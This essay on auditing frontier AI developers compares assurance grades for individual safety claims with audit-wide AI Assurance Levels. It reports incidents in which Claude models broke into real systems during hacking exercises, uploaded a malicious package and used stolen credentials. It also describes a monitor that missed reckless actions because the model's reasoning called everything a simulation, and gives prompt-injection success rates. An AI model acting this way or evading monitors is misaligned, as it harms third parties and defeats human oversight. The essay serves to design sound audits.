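| The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks | Task definitions and scoring rules | Logs, model fingerprint, rerun of a sample | Reasonable | "In our opinion, the scores follow the stated rules in all material respects." |
| All the risk evaluations used the final version | The statement itself | Logs, and the card's later account of an earlier version | Reasonable, but qualified unless Anthropic corrects it | "In our opinion, except for several biology scores, the evaluations used the final version." |
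| The model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5, and better than Mythos 5, in the automated behavioural audit | Scoring guide for the audit | Transcripts, the same test version for all three models, a check of the grading by people | Reasonable | "In our opinion, the comparison follows the stated scoring guide." |
| The model worked around safeguards or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | Definition of the behaviour, and a list of what Anthropic monitored | Flagged cases, and a sample of unflagged ones | Limited | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the stated rate is too low." |
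| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) in Fable 5.1 | Definition of critical severity | Records of internal and external attacks | Reasonable, on the records only | "In our opinion, no case on record at the release date met the definition." |
| The model does not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons | A definition in words, with no decision rule | Expert ratings and independent elicitation | None yet; limited with a decision rule | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the results meet the published rule." |
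| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress | A number, but "sustained" and "caused" need definitions | Internal measures, many of them secret | None yet; limited with definitions | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest a doubling, as defined." |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | No agreed meaning of "low" | Partial | None | "We give no conclusion on this claim." |

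The rate of 0.01 per cent gets only limited assurance because the monitoring might have missed cases. A practitioner can check every flagged case, but any missed ones are among the unflagged completions. Someone would have to review about 30,000 completions to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case that occurs once in 10,000. Another AI model could do most of the reading, but it might miss the same cases if it came from the same developer.

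The jailbreak claim is different because Anthropic worded it as a statement about its own search, so it would be true even if the company had hardly looked for jailbreaks. The practitioner should therefore describe how many people tried to break the safeguards and for how long. This kind of summary of work belongs to limited assurance reports, but the claim needs one even though it receives reasonable assurance.

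Definitions alone wouldn't be enough for the claim about the pace of progress. If a practitioner knew of METR's view that earlier models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, they would have to resolve its conflict with the claim before giving even limited assurance.

### The weakest necessary support

A broad conclusion usually depends on several narrower claims, and it is no stronger than the weakest claim it needs. Suppose a developer concludes that its model can't help anyone design a new weapon. The argument works only if the test scores are correct, the testers brought out the model's full ability, and the tests cover the methods an attacker would use. If the chances that these are true are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the chance that all three are true is at most 0.60.

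The chance that all three are true is at most 0.60. It is exactly 0.60 if the other two fail only when the tests missed the attacker's methods. At worst, the failures never coincide, so their chances add up to 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.65, leaving a 0.35 chance that all three are true. If the three are independent, the chance is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.456. The conclusion could still be true by luck if one of the three is false, but the argument would no longer be a reason to believe it.

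In the independent case, making the scores certain would raise the result only from 0.456 to 0.48, while improving test coverage from 0.60 to 0.80 would raise it to 0.608. A developer that pays for reasonable assurance on its scores but neglects test coverage spends money where it helps the conclusion least, like the manufacturer whose Scope 1 and 2 figures were a tenth of its total.

The rule doesn't apply to supports that back each other up. In its August risk report, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. But it also considers such misalignment "very unlikely", and harm would require both the misalignment and a failure of the safeguards. To use invented figures, if the misalignment had a 5 per cent chance of occurring and the safeguards then had a 40 per cent chance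 of failing, the combined risk would be 2 per cent. The claim that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen is a necessary support, because one overlooked route could make the conclusion wrong even if every other claim were right. The practitioner should work out which supports are necessary before grading any of them.

Similarly, a conclusion can get at most limited assurance if a necessary support can get only limited assurance, and none if a necessary support can get none. The levels describe how thoroughly a practitioner looked for errors in a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. For example, a practitioner could have reasonable assurance that a developer calculated a 30 per cent risk correctly, and the risk would still be 30 per cent. Assigning 0.95 to reasonable assurance and 0.80 to limited assurance and multiplying them would give a number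 with no evidence behind it. Realistic probabilities would need another source, such as a record of how often past conclusions at each level turned out to be wrong, and no such record seems to exist for AI safety reports.

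## Grading each claim or grading the whole audit

The main alternative to grading each claim is to give the whole audit a single grade. Brundage and colleagues propose four such grades, the AI Assurance Levels AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor trusts much of what the developer says and looks mainly at one system. At the higher levels, the auditor verifies more directly, covers more of the company and tries to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes.

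### The four AI Assurance Levels

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Limited | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of the model through an API, and a few internal documents | Samples of logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across departments | All models, including their internals, and any process or decision | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
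| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Completely new methods of evasion |
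| Ready, as forecast in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments are made soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer reach at least AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon aim for AAL-2.

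The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR. In that review, METR found Anthropic's evidence reasonably complete and its redactions justified on balance.

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. The closest published example may be METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a high level of access, but the assessment covered one topic, while AAL-2 also covers company practices more broadly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could only list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When auditors get deeper access, readers may see a smaller share of the evidence and have to trust the auditor more, which makes a clear grade more important.

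### Comparison with limited and reasonable assurance

AAL-1 is called "limited assurance", like the accountants' lower level, and its conclusions have a similar form. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. But an AAL-1 auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value, while a practitioner giving limited assurance under ISSA 5000 must follow up any sign of a material misstatement. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

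Reasonable assurance probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, as a practitioner does for reasonable assurance, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance can't simply assume that, because managers might override the controls.

AALs can't match limited and reasonable assurance exactly, because an AAL combines several things that accountants keep separate. It rises as the audit goes deeper, covers more of the company and becomes more resistant to deception. A practitioner with complete logs could give reasonable assurance on one test score in a week or two without examining anything else in the company, but no AAL describes such an engagement.

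Under Section 5.8 of the paper, an audit report should state the scope, one level of assurance for the whole report, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. The section neither mentions nor rules out separate levels for individual findings. Since the auditor has to give reasons for each conclusion, the report would already contain much of the material needed to grade findings separately.

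### An alignment conclusion that missed something

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but then treats it as representative of the whole. This is a serious objection to claim-level grades, since each grade covers one part.

Anthropic's alignment conclusion for Claude Mythos 5 is a good test of the objection. In the June system card, Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions as very low. Its evidence included an automated behavioural audit of about 2,900 simulated sessions. Overall, Anthropic considered Mythos 5 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Claude Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other earlier models. It also disclosed that Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless actions to finish a task.

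In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

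All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. Anthropic may therefore already have had the transcript of the Mythos 5 run in its records when it published the June card.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran eight models through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Opus 4.8, which had ranked close to it in June, did so in 39 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had ranked lower, in 22 per cent. Anthropic had described the newer Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the behavioural audit, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, but in the simulated exercise Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31 per cent of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent.

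These rates need to be read with caution because the automated tester actively tried to bring out bad behaviour, and models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. Anthropic is reluctant to rank its models by the results. The June scores were probably correct for the situations they covered, but Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

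The incidents don't refute the June conclusion outright either. The models kept to their assigned tasks, didn't try to hide what they had done, and ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. But Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and has since raised its risk rating.

Grading each claim would have worked fairly well here. A practitioner could have given reasonable assurance on the behavioural audit scores and none on the risk rating, and both grades would still be right. Readers would have known in June that nobody outside the company had vouched for the "very low" rating. An AAL-1 auditor, with a few weeks of API access, would probably have missed the problem too.

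Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early versions of some exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An AAL-2 auditor who read the decision records and interviewed staff might have found this choice and asked about it before the release, but no check of the card's claims would have revealed it.

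### Four kinds of abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which abstraction errors arise. Claim-level grades make some of them worse and expose others.

Portfolio blindness means examining a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Claim-level grades make this worse if the claims all come from one model's system card. One of the September incidents involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, and readers would have learned nothing about it from perfect grades on every claim in the Mythos 5 card. The developer could reduce the problem by listing all the models it runs, including internal ones, and marking those the practitioner left out as "not examined". An AAL-1 audit has the same weakness because it covers only one system.

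Configuration drift means the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. Grading each claim exposes this well, provided the claim names its configuration. In the June card, Anthropic reported how often malicious instructions hidden in web pages took control of Mythos 5 while it used a browser. They succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts without safeguards, 6.5 per cent with the safeguards then in use, and none with an updated set that Anthropic planned to introduce. All three figures could get reasonable assurance, but only the 6.5 per cent figure described the product people were using. A single grade for the whole audit doesn't show which figure applies.

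The testing hardware is also part of the configuration. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs used whichever processor was available. When Anthropic repeated the test on one fixed processor type, the average speed-up for Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 times to 51 times.

Parts that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. For example, a developer might claim that its model writes out its reasoning and that a monitor reads this reasoning to catch reckless actions. Both claims could pass separate checks. But when Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. Separate grades make this kind of error worse by leading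 readers to assume that the whole is as sound as its parts. The remedy is to add a claim about the combination, such as "the monitor catches reckless actions by this model", and to test and grade that claim too.

The last kind is a mismatch between security boundaries. A developer may protect its public product well but do little to secure its model weights, the files that contain the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's filters. A practitioner could correctly give the filters a high grade even though the main danger was theft of the weights. If the developer has made no claim about the security of its weights, the report won't grade it, and readers may not notice the omission. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by having auditors evaluate the company's practices against outside standards as well as verify its claims. A report with claim-level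 grades could come close by using a fixed list of topics on which the developer must make a claim or explain why it hasn't.

The objection is therefore strongest against a table of claims the developer picked, and weaker against one that includes an inventory of models, claims about whole systems and a list of required topics.

A single grade also hides differences that claim-level grades would show. For example, METR's November review was reassuring about catastrophic risk but less so about the early-warning threshold. One AAL for that work would have shown how thorough METR had been overall, but not how strong the evidence was for each conclusion.

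### Easy claims and expired grades

The claims that are easiest to check tend to get the best grades, whether or not they matter. Suppose a safety report contains 40 claims, and a practitioner gives reasonable assurance on 36 test scores and none on the four conclusions about catastrophic risk. The developer could truthfully advertise that 90 per cent of its claims have reasonable assurance.

The simplest remedy is to ban such counts and put the most important claims at the top of the table, even when their grade is "none". The practitioner or a standard-setter, not the developer, should decide which claims are important. The table should also link each conclusion to the claims it depends on, so that 36 strong scores can't distract readers from one claim that lacks support. An audit-wide grade doesn't solve the problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is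 most legible instead of what is most relevant to risk, and this can happen even in an audit that lasts months.

Some claims are also harder to check than they look because, as with an injury rate, it is difficult to make sure that nothing has been left out. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. A practitioner could have confirmed that number from the search results and still had the wrong total, because the search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had engaged to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

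Grades also expire, so Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often auditors check something to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the product's behaviour continuously and automatically. Under their rule, findings lapse after a material change, but there is no consensus yet on how large a change to a model must be to count as material.

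Claim-level grades make expiry easier to handle. A score for one version stays correct for that version, though it matters less once people use another. When a company replaces a filter, only the old filter's grade expires. An audit-wide grade must either lapse for the whole company because of one new filter or stay in place when part of the work is out of date.

Expiry conditions should cover new evidence as well as changes to the model. The discovery of the incidents was enough to make Anthropic's June risk rating outdated, without any change to Mythos 5. Anthropic also soon revised its July explanation that the incidents were closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and analysing the models' internal activity, it concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness were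 involved. A grade on either statement should have come with a condition such as "valid until the developer learns of a serious incident or revises its explanation".

### Safety cases with confidence for each step

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author can say how much confidence each step deserves. Anthropic did a simple version of this in the June card for two ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm.

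| Reason to expect no serious harm | If the model undermined research at other AI developers | If the model undermined decisions in major governments |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably has no tendency to do this | Moderate | Moderate |
| Its use is limited | Moderate | Moderate |
| Someone would probably notice | Weak | Weak |

In these ratings, "moderate" is the developer's own view of how much a factor reduces the risk, whereas an assurance level describes how thoroughly an outsider checked a claim. Readers need both because neither can be inferred from the other.

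A safety case is better than a flat table at showing what happens when one step fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lack of a harmful tendency multiplies the risk by 0.3, limited use by another 0.3, and the chance of someone noticing by 0.7. Together they leave 6.3 per cent of the original risk. Without the first factor, 21 per cent remains, more than three times as much. In the June card, both arguments relied on the same alignment assessment as evidence for the lack of a harmful tendency, so a flaw in that assessment would weaken both.

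Words such as "moderate" are too vague for a calculation like this, and precise numbers could suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A practitioner could check a rating only if the developer published a rule for assigning it, for example that "moderate" requires two independent kinds of evidence. Without such a rule, the ratings still show where the developer thinks its argument is weak.

A developer can also state in advance what would undermine its argument. The risk report for Mythos Preview, on which the June conclusion relied heavily, has a section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment. A somewhat more precise list of this kind could define when a grade expires.

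Safety cases don't compete directly with AALs, because auditors verify most or all aspects of the developer's safety cases at AAL-2 and everything material at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues would eventually like a safety case for the whole organisation, and regard the AALs as an early step towards one.

### One level for the audit and one for each claim

A hybrid report would give one AAL for the audit and a separate level for each claim. The AAL would show how much of the company the auditor saw and what kinds of deception they could have missed. The first page of a report on an invented developer could look like this.

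| Part of the report | Level | When the level lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The audit as a whole, covering two products and one internal model, but not the security of the model weights | AAL-2 | After 12 months, or after a serious incident |
| The risk from misalignment is low | None | Not applicable |
| The monitor catches reckless actions by the internal model | Limited | When the model or the monitor changes |
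| The filter blocks forbidden requests in both products | Limited | When the developer replaces the filter |
| The named version of the model got the stated scores on dangerous-ability tests | Reasonable | Never, for that version |

The AAL would also limit the assurance level each claim could receive. An auditor with only API access can't give reasonable assurance that a developer reported every test run, because checking that requires the developer's logs. A high AAL wouldn't raise any claim's level by itself, since an auditor could spend years inside a company and still have no agreed definition of "low" risk.

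The main danger of the hybrid is that readers will look only at the top line. Investors in earlier experiments trusted unassured data more when it appeared beside audited accounts, and "AAL-2" could have the same effect on a claim with no assurance. The example therefore puts the claim about misalignment directly below the top line. The report should also leave out the names of the AALs, since "limited" would otherwise have two meanings on one page.

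Grading each claim should not add much work to an AAL-2 audit, because the auditor already has to reproduce some of the developer's tests and record the reasons for each conclusion. Deciding on the levels and defending them would still take time, and a developer might dispute every grade of "none".

### Buyers, insurers and regulators

Claim-level grades with expiry conditions probably serve an enterprise buyer best. A bank that wants an AI agent to read web pages needs to know how often hidden instructions can take control of the agent with the safeguards the bank will get. An AAL for the developer doesn't provide that rate. It can still help a smaller company without AI expertise narrow its choice of suppliers, and Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to make checking suppliers cheaper.

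An insurer needs different information depending on whom it insures. If it insures a business that uses an AI model, it can use the claim-level grades on that model's safeguards and a quick warning when one lapses. If it insures the developer, or many businesses that rely on the same model, one flaw could lead to many insurance claims at once. A safety case that states the confidence in each step is more useful here because it shows which failures would happen together. The insurer would also want an audit-wide level, to know how much of the company the auditor had seen. It would still need loss data to set a price, since neither an AAL nor a "moderate" rating is a probability.

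Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help insurers price the operational risks of using AI systems more than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Some of them have an interest in that outcome. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, and The Decoder lists the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the paper's authors work, among AVERI's funders.

A regulator has the strongest reason to want an audit-wide minimum, because it has to worry about deliberate deception and systems that a developer never mentions. Illinois's audit law doesn't specify a level of assurance, and requiring an AAL would make developers' audits more similar in depth. The regulator should also list claims that every developer has to submit for grading. Otherwise, a company could pass an AAL-2 audit and still publish its most important conclusion unchecked. Fortune (2026) reports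 that some people read parts of the EU's AI Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

However, no level of assurance can replace a missing standard. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, treats catastrophic risk as acceptably mitigated if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it. Two AAL-4 auditors with complete access to the same company could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Before a regulator requires a conclusion on such a test, it has to decide how to measure the benefits and the risk, and who compares them.
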